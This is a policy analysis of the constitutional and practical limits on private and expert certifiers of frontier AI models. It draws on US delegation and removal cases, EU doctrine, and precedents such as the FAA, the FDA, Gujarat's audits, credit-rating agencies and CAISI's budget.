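The rules are tighter when Congress gives power to people outside government. A 1935 statute let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests could conflict with those of the companies they governed. Congress then passed a law that let boards of coal companies only propose minimum prices, which an agency could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court called this arrangement "unquestionably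 valid".

The FCC's fund raised the same issue, because a private non-profit company runs it and estimates its costs each quarter. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. Anyone who objects to a decision by the company can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court answered that it doesn't matter how often an agency changes a private body's recommendations, provided they cannot take effect without the agency's approval.

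Under that answer, the Commerce Department could adopt every recommendation from a private AI verifier for ten years and still satisfy the Constitution. Letting the verifier's decisions take effect whenever the department doesn't object would be riskier. The FCC's rules "deemed" each quarter's figure approved after 14 days, but the Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the estimates and set the figure itself before the 14 days began. A statute that made a verifier's refusal final unless an official objected within two weeks could not be defended on that ground.

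Appeals courts have disagreed about how much review is enough. In 2020 Congress let a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The appeals court in New Orleans struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could reject a rule for conflicting with the statute but not for being unwise. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change the rules itself. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St Louis then rejected challenges to the law. In 2024 the New Orleans court accepted the new arrangement for writing rules but rejected the arrangement for enforcing them, because the Authority could investigate, charge and penalise people before the FTC reviewed the case.

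In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three of the latest rulings and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. Opponents of the horseracing Authority can argue that it differs from the FCC's private administrator because it drafts rules and prosecutes people, while the administrator may not make policy. The Authority's defenders can argue that in both schemes, someone who loses before the private body can ask the agency to decide again.

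This review may also have to come before the private body's decision takes effect. FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit provisionally blocked the expulsion until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed it, because a brokerage that had already closed would gain little from winning later.

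Based on these cases, a cautious drafter could adopt the working rule that a private body may test and advise if a public official can review and overrule its conclusion before it binds anyone.

### Three jobs for a private verifier

The safest approach is for **the verifier only to file a report**, as the FRONTIER Act mostly provides, because an unfavourable report on Northlake would not itself stop sales of Osprey. Publicly traded American companies have long had to hire private auditors and file the auditors' opinions with the SEC.

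The bill asks IVOs to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a policy question. An IVO may give its opinion on this, just as a newspaper may. But it would be a problem if later regulations obliged Northlake to follow the IVO's recommendations, because a private company would then be deciding how much risk the public must accept. The Under Secretary would have approved the IVO's methods when she licensed it, but that would not be enough, because she would not have reviewed its conclusion about Osprey. Kalkar and colleagues similarly say that IVOs should not decide which risks warrant regulatory intervention, but their concern is ideological capture.

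**A certificate that the developer needs before release.** Suppose an IVO refuses to certify Osprey on 1 March, and the Commerce Department takes until 1 June to decide Northlake's appeal. Northlake has lost three months of sales because a private firm refused the certificate. The government would argue that Congress imposed the ban on uncertified release and the IVO only reported whether Osprey met the condition for lifting it. It could cite *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), in which the Court let Congress make tobacco inspection rules depend on a vote of the growers. That argument is fairly good if the IVO counts successful attacks in a test that officials have specified, but much weaker if the IVO decides whether safeguards are "adequate".

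Congress could avoid the dispute by having the IVO make a recommendation and an official issue or refuse the certificate. The MONITOR Act's combination of private testing and a separate approval would fit the rule if a public official gave the approval. The official should also review favourable recommendations, because developers will not appeal against them and a scheme that relied on appeals would never catch an IVO that was too lenient. An IVO's independence from the industry also matters legally. A verifier that took money from one developer while blocking another's model would closely resemble the coal producers in Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), whom Congress had unconstitutionally empowered to regulate their competitors.

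**A report that obliges an agency to act.** Under this design, if an IVO found Osprey's safeguards inadequate, the Commerce Secretary would have to suspend the model. This design is the least likely of the three to be upheld, because it reverses the arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite* and makes the official subordinate to the private body. Congress could instead require the Secretary to open a proceeding within ten days of the report, or to publish reasons for doing nothing. The Secretary would still make the decision, which is also why the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure stays within the rule.

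These cases concern federal power. The limits on state power come mainly from state constitutions, and California's designated verifiers raise little difficulty anyway because developers don't have to use them.

### Expert panels and the Braidwood case

Congress could avoid the limits on private power by making the experts public officials. The Constitution's Appointments Clause would then control who appoints them. The president must nominate "principal" officers and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior" officers, but those officers need a superior who directs and supervises their work.

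The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) is the closest precedent for a panel whose technical judgments have legal force. The case concerned the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 unpaid doctors, researchers and other experts who review the evidence on preventive care, such as cancer screening, and grade each service. The grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover services graded A or B at no charge to the patient. More than 40 services have those grades, and The Regulatory Review's *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (2025) reports that more than 150 million privately insured people had a stake in the case.

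Braidwood, a wellness company with about 70 employees, did not want to cover some of these services. It argued that the panel's members were principal officers whom no president had nominated. Two lower courts agreed. The appeals court reasoned that no politician could be supervising the members, because the statute calls them "independent" and says they should be free of political pressure as far as practicable.

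The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It let the panel keep its legal power because it found the panel less independent than the statute seemed to promise. The Court held that the Health Secretary supervises the members in two ways. He can dismiss them whenever he likes, because no statute says otherwise. He can also block a new A or B grade, because insurers do not have to act on it for at least a year and he can review it in that time. The Court took "independent" to mean that members should not let their universities, hospitals or professional associations influence them unduly. Even if the word also gave them some protection from the Secretary, it would cover only how they reach a recommendation, not what he does with it afterwards.

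The Secretary cannot order the panel to give a service an A or a B, so a similar AI panel would limit a politician in only one direction. If the government could halt a model only after the panel found it dangerous, the Secretary could still allow that model but could not halt one the panel considered harmless. If developers needed the panel's certificate before release, he could block a model that had passed but not release one that had failed. He could, however, replace the panel's members, as the health secretary did with the government's separate panel of vaccine advisers in June 2025.

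Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the majority had pieced together the Secretary's power to appoint the panel from general laws. One lets the director of a health research agency "convene" the panel, and another transfers such officials' functions to the Secretary. The director had chosen the members until June 2023, when the Secretary reappointed them during the lawsuit. An AI statute could avoid this argument by stating who appoints the experts, who reviews their findings and how long the reviewer has before a finding takes effect.

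*Braidwood* also exposes a weakness in the illustrative clause under which an institute's finding on intrusion capability binds the Commerce Secretary. Nobody above the institute's head could correct a finding, so a court might decide that she was a principal officer, whom the president must nominate and the Senate confirm. Her appointment would then be invalid if the Secretary had made it. By contrast, the health department's scientific findings on drugs can bind the Attorney General because a principal officer makes them.

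The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is easier to defend legally. It lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, who works below him in the department, and its expert panels only advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking IVO licences.

Congress can't avoid these rules by calling a government panel private. It set up the board that oversees company auditors as a non-profit corporation, but in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Court treated the board's members as officers and struck down part of their protection from dismissal.

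### What is left of protection from dismissal

For ninety years Congress could also protect experts by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but overruled that case in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

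The Court held that the president must be able to dismiss people who exercise executive power, which includes making binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing on the government's behalf. It also described carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power. Refusing to certify Heron would almost certainly be an exercise of executive power, so an AI commission with the power to refuse could not have this protection from dismissal. Dozens of agencies have similar clauses, which now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). One of these agencies is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an obvious model for an AI certifier.

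On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to uphold removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the founders thought "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference", according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow. An AI certifier would struggle to claim the same exception, because it is based on a tradition that goes back to the first national banks.

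*Slaughter* leaves more room for a body that only investigates and reports. The Court noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress to legislate, and said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. The illustrative board that tests models and publishes findings might keep its protection from removal on this basis. The National Transportation Safety Board is a less certain case because it investigates accidents but also decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended.

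Inferior officers are the other possible exception. The Court has twice let Congress restrict the dismissal of certain inferior officers, and it did not say in *Slaughter* whether those decisions still stand. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), patent judges with protection from dismissal counted as inferior officers once a superior could review their decisions. Congress might therefore protect the scientists on an AI panel from dismissal and let the Secretary overrule them. This would be worth trying, but the statute should specify what happens if a court strikes down the protection. The Court noted in *Slaughter* that it has usually removed only the invalid clause, which leaves the agency with all its powers and less independence than Congress intended.

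### Why more binding findings need more political control

Taken together, these rules let Congress give an evaluator legal power or protection from politicians, but rarely much of both.

| Legal force of the finding | Who could make it | Control the Constitution probably requires |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and the public read it | A private body, or an investigative board | Little |
| An official must consider it | A private body or an expert panel | The official makes the decision |
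| It binds unless an official overrules it | A panel that a department head appoints | The department head can review each finding and probably dismiss members |
| It is final within the government | An official whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms | The president can dismiss the official at will |

Congress tried to avoid this trade-off in 1985. A budget law told the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to calculate the spending cuts needed to reach a deficit target, and required the president to order those cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement because an official whom only Congress can remove may not carry out the law. GAO still writes influential reports. Congress could place an AI evaluator there, free of presidential control, but could not make its findings binding on the Commerce Secretary.

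The majority in *Slaughter* defended political control by arguing that voters need to know whom to blame. It added that commissioners whom the president doesn't control tend to become more subservient to Congress. For AI, the argument about blame is stronger for some decisions than for others. Voters should be able to punish whoever decides how much risk of a cyberattack to accept in return for a model's benefits. They have much less interest in electing someone to count how often Heron took over a network, and a president who wanted to favour an ally would have a reason to interfere with the count. Congress should therefore leave the count to the experts and allow the Secretary to overrule them only openly.

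### Safeguards that remain

**Published methods.** A duty to publish test methods in advance would also expose any change made to help or hurt one developer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. But a president could still have officials change the methods for everyone, and the duty would do little for secret tests.

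**Reasons for overruling experts.** A statute could require a Secretary who rejects a panel's finding to publish the finding and answer its evidence in writing within, say, 15 days. This is probably the strongest safeguard left. Suppose the panel found that Heron took over the test network in 6 of 19 attempts, and the Secretary certified it as lacking the capability. If he wrote that the network had outdated security software, someone could check whether it did. If he ignored the six attempts, a court could overturn the certificate, provided someone had the right to sue. Congress should name the Secretary as the decision-maker in the statute, since the APA does not cover the president's own decisions.

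**Fixed terms and qualifications.** A remark in *Slaughter* suggests that officials may have limited terms even if the president can dismiss them before those terms end. A five-year term would therefore give an evaluator no right to stay. It would mainly make her departure noticeable, since a new president who wanted her gone would have to dismiss her instead of waiting for the usual change of staff. Requirements for expertise and for financial independence from developers would restrict who can replace her, so a president who fired a virologist would have to find another qualified person.

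**Separate funding.** In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a charge with no numerical limit, which a private company collected under an agency's supervision. Congress could fund AI evaluations in the same way, through the kind of common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. If the evaluations cost $60 million a year and the covered developers together earned $120 billion, each would pay 0.05 percent of its revenue, so Northlake would owe $3 million on revenue of $6 billion. In 2024, the Court also upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from outside the annual budget. Separate funding protects an evaluator from a hostile budget committee and from depending on individual clients, but not from a president who can dismiss the person who spends the money.

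**Voting rules.** Congress could require four votes out of five before a commission refuses a certificate, or a minimum number of members before it acts at all. The Congressional Research Service suggests both kinds of rule as ways to limit one party's control, but warns that they may slow an agency down or stop it from acting. If a president dismissed the minority members of an AI commission, it might have too few members left to decide anything. No new model could then reach the market if the law required the commission's approval, and if the commission instead had the power to halt models, it could not stop a dangerous one. Such rules therefore suit a body whose inaction would do limited harm, and a statute that used them would have to say who acts in an emergency.

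### The limits in European law

European courts have been more concerned with how much discretion an outside body has than with who can dismiss its members. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, delegated a scheme for equalizing scrap metal prices to two Brussels bodies set up under private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levy it owed under the scheme, and the Court of Justice ruled for the company in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, which it could supervise strictly against objective criteria. Delegating wide discretion would let the other body make policy in its place.

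The Court applied this rule more flexibly in the short-selling case, *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A 2012 regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, restrict short selling in an emergency, and Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the regulation limited its use. The agency could act only if there was a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult others and review its measures at least every three months.

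The *Meroni* doctrine does not limit the AI Office much at present, because the Commission itself holds the power to restrict a model, while the scientific panel and outside experts only assist it. The doctrine would matter if the EU created a separate agency for AI. That agency could run a specified network test on Heron and, after the Court of Justice's 2014 ruling, could perhaps suspend the model for three months on listed criteria. It probably could not have open-ended power to decide which systemic risks are acceptable.

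Private certifiers have a larger role in Europe than the American cases might suggest. Many medical devices there need a certificate from a private "notified body" before they can be sold, and national authorities designate and supervise these bodies.

EU law also allows, and sometimes requires, more independence than *Slaughter* permits for American agencies with executive power. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice held that Germany had broken EU law by letting state governments supervise its data protection authorities, which were meant to have "complete independence". If its criteria were narrow, an EU agency for AI could have directors whom no politician could dismiss for an unwelcome finding. Congress could give an American agency much looser criteria, but the president could dismiss its head for refusing to certify a favoured company's model.

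## Whether certifiers keep up and stay independent in practice

The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it certified the aircraft in March 2017, and two crashes within about two years killed 346 people. Certifiers with adequate powers can still fail if they are short of staff or too close to the companies they check. Other industries have decades of experience with both problems, though only some of it applies to AI.

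### How the FAA delegated its work to Boeing

American law lets the FAA hand certification work to qualified people in industry, and the agency has done so for more than fifty years. Under a programme it created in 2005, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to check its designs on the FAA's behalf. The unit was supposed to handle routine designs, while the FAA kept the new or safety-critical ones.

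In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) takes these figures from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020). The delegated plans included those for flight controls and the stabilizer, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. These plans covered the software that investigators later identified as contributing to both crashes.

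That software, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. Courthouse News reported that Boeing changed the software during development and told the FAA staff who took part in flight tests, but the engineers responsible for certification never heard about the changes. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so the process was inadequate.

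In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who represented the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House committee found several cases in which these employees did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. It also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the inspector general also concluded that Boeing's unit was not independent enough.

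American airlines had an excellent safety record while delegation was in place, with one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 across more than ten million flights a year. The system seems to have worked well for familiar technology but badly for a new feature in an old design, which the FAA's guidance did not adequately address. That is a bad sign for AI, where almost every model has some capability that its predecessor lacked.

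In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must now check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating a critical design feature. It can also impose larger fines on companies that put pressure on their FAA representatives.

The pressure continued, according to reports from the inspector general, an expert panel and whistleblowers cited in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew out of a two-month-old 737 MAX shortly after take-off, and that October the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. Since the fault arose in manufacturing, it is weak evidence about how well the FAA now certifies designs, but it suggests that a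 new statute had not resolved the agency's general difficulty in supervising Boeing.

The FAA has since found a good way to test a delegate. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the agency found comparable production quality whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the job to Boeing in July 2026, according to the FAA (2026). The comparison is useful but favors Boeing, because the company knew the agency was watching and had a strong reason to be careful.

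An AI agency would face the same temptation to delegate more work as a release date approached. Its statute could list the judgments that officials must make themselves, such as whether a new capability is dangerous. It could also require developers to report every significant change made to a model after evaluators first see it. If Northlake gave its Heron model a new tool for scanning networks a week before release, it would have to tell the people responsible for the certificate. Unlike Boeing's unit, licensed verifiers would at least work for a company separate from the developer. But the FAA had inspectors who knew how to do the job, so it could compare Boeing's work with its own. A new AI agency might start delegating before it had such inspectors.

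### Fees and deadlines at the FDA

In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to decide on a new drug, although the statute gave it 180 days. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for applications. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and on most priority drugs within six. It later shortened the standard target to 10 months. A company now pays more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data.

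The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and decisions came faster. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. It also found that companies had withdrawn a slightly higher share of the newer drugs for safety reasons, though the size of the difference depended on which years it compared.

Deadlines may themselves have done some harm. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drug approvals bunched together in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning.

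Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. But Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012, using a wider set of safety problems. In 2021 the economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December and at the end of each month, and that patients report more harm from drugs approved at those times.

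The pattern is more likely to come from some reviewers no longer asking questions when time runs out than from the difficulty of the applications. Difficult applications may take longer to review and cause more trouble later, which would explain part of the pattern. But this would also predict problems with drugs approved after their deadlines, and the 2008 study included those drugs in its comparison group.

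FDA fees are a fairly good precedent for AI certification, because a company owes them whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it cannot seek US approval from a more lenient agency. The weakness is that the fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the industry, which gives companies a say in how quickly it reviews their products.

The evidence on FDA deadlines applies less directly to the Gottheimer–Lawler bill. If the FDA misses its target, the drug stays off the market, so a reviewer under pressure has to approve or refuse it. Under the bill, a model would go on sale even if an overworked evaluator did nothing. The FDA's experience is therefore a better guide to a statute that keeps a model off the market until officials decide. Such a statute could require testers to file their results, including a list of unfinished tests,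 a week before the decision, so that outsiders could see whether officials had approved a model with important work undone.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, as developers would under the FRONTIER Act. Auditors often charged less than the required measurements would have cost, so some presumably never took the measurements.

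*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator at all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, each had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

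Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. False readings were especially common for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7 percent of plants over the particulate limit when 59 percent actually were. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants became cleaner.

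Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly for the plants that had not chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, and a licensing authority that screened auditors only for honesty would have missed the problem. The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

In a second experiment in Gujarat, the regulator doubled its own inspections of some plants from two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution, according to preliminary results in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). The researchers suggest this was because penalties were still several steps away from an inspection. Better audits may have worked because they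 gave the regulator reliable evidence against the worst polluters, whom it punishes most severely. Under the FRONTIER Act, Northlake might likewise not improve its safeguards even if verifiers told the truth, since an unfavourable report would have few direct consequences.

The common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI closely resembles the Gujarat arrangement, but AI verification is harder to check. An air sample takes 30 to 45 minutes and has a right answer. If a second team fails to get past Heron's safeguards, that doesn't show the first team's result was wrong, because the second team may just be less skilled.

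AI verifiers would also write far fewer reports to recheck. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings had about an 89 percent chance that someone would repeat at least one of them. At the same rate, an AI verifier that wrote two reports a year for one developer would have only a 36 percent chance of a recheck that year. But five developers would need only about ten reports a year, so officials could recheck half of them, which would raise the chance to 75 percent.

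Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, on a much larger scale. From the 1970s, bond issuers began to pay for the ratings, which investors had previously bought. Regulators also gave ratings legal effect, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of them, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

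Part of the failure was honest error, since the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But there is also evidence of bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the issuer and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite evidence that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients.

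Competition among credit rating agencies did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies issued higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. This is evidence against the hope that competing AI verifiers would develop stricter tests, at least while developers choose among them. Investors can also eventually compare ratings with the outcomes of thousands of bonds, a check that AI verifiers would lack. If reputation did not keep rating agencies honest even with that check, it will probably do less for verifiers whose worst mistakes may show up once in decades.

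Congress may find it hard to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed company auditors' incentives. Starting with a central fund might be easier for AI, because developers do not yet have long-standing relationships with licensed verifiers.

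### How much time each model could get

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much, a little under $90 million, and more than three times as many staff.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Members of the House Science Committee tried to add more money to a narrower bill in June, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, Transformer reports.

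A rough calculation shows what these sums could buy. Suppose that:

- five developers each release a frontier model every two months, the average gap that Kalkar and colleagues give, which makes 30 releases a year or seven to eight a quarter
- each CAISI employee costs $400,000 a year, including computing and secure offices
- half the staff test new American models, while the rest write standards, study foreign models and run the organisation
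- each evaluator works 220 days a year.

| Annual budget | Staff | Evaluators for new releases | Evaluator-days per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million (now) | 37 or 38 | 19 | About 140 |
| $20 million (the House limit) | 50 | 25 | About 180 |
| $100 million (the June draft) | 250 | 125 | About 920 |

With its present budget, CAISI could therefore give each model a team of seven for four weeks, which is enough for a serious look at one or two dangers but not for a full review. If the team split its time equally among cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and safeguards, each would get 35 person-days. An attempt to bypass a model's safeguards that took testers 400 hours would use 50 person-days. The draft's $100 million would pay for a team of 46 for the same four weeks.

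The current figure is probably optimistic for an approval system. If developers also had to submit one substantially modified version for every new model, evaluators would have half as much time for each submission. Releases also tend to cluster. If all five developers submitted a model on the same day, a 30-day review would allow only about 70 evaluator-days per model, even if CAISI had no other models to test.

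More money would help CAISI only if it could find people to hire. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that with $100 million a year, CAISI would be limited more by the scarcity of experts, whom AI companies can pay more, than by the cost of computing. Special hiring rules would let it recruit faster but would not close the pay gap. Since many of these experts would come from the developers, the institute also recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period for people who move between CAISI and the developers.

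A small agency may also depend on the companies for its methods. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with developers on ways to measure how far AI systems can improve themselves, using the developers' own data. The institute accepts that industry has to contribute, because companies employ most of the experts, but it warns that whoever designs such a measure largely decides what counts as dangerous. It wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decisions on the text.

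### CAISI in June and July 2026

CAISI had little influence on the government's two most important decisions about frontier models this year, according to Transformer. These were the Commerce Department's restriction of Anthropic's models in June and the administration's delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the restriction, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

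Much of this account depends on anonymous sources, and officials could have had good reasons to consider more than CAISI's tests, such as intelligence about who was using the model. But other events support the same conclusion. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with three developers. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

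UK AISI has no power over releases either, but it appears to have more influence. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI could have reported its findings privately or in classified form, so the comparison may be unfair. UK AISI also has closer links to people in power. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director.

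Transformer suggests that Congress could protect CAISI by writing its role into law, but officials could still ignore it. A more useful clause would require the Commerce Secretary to obtain a written finding from CAISI before restricting a model, or within a few days afterward in an emergency, and to publish an unclassified summary. The Secretary could still disagree with the finding. With such a clause in place in June, Anthropic and the public would have learned whether the government's testers thought the jailbreak was serious.

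### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

A politician who finds it awkward to ignore experts may be able to replace them. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive, and when. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually adopts the committee's advice, and most private insurers must then cover the vaccines without charge. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members.

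Kennedy said the committee had too many conflicts of interest and had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines. He also gave a political reason, that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of members until 2028. The members' staggered four-year terms, a common way to stop one administration from controlling a panel, did not protect them. Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or the government's response to Covid. Later that month the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, although earlier research had not found that it caused harm.

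The CDC director's review of the committee's advice did not provide much protection either. In August the White House dismissed the director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate had confirmed her. She testified that Kennedy had told her to commit in advance to approving the committee's recommendations, which he denied.

An AI panel would be open to the same treatment. If the law let the government halt a model only after a panel found it dangerous, a Secretary who wanted to protect a developer could appoint members unlikely to find its models dangerous. The new panel would have the same legal authority as the old one, and many people would not notice the difference.

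The American Academy of Pediatrics responded to the vaccine decisions by publishing its own vaccine schedule, and several states began issuing joint recommendations. They could do this because they had access to most of the same evidence. Outsiders could not evaluate an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission. A statute that created an AI panel could therefore require developers to give a second evaluator, such as a body that reports to Congress, the same access as the panel and let it publish its results without the Secretary's approval.
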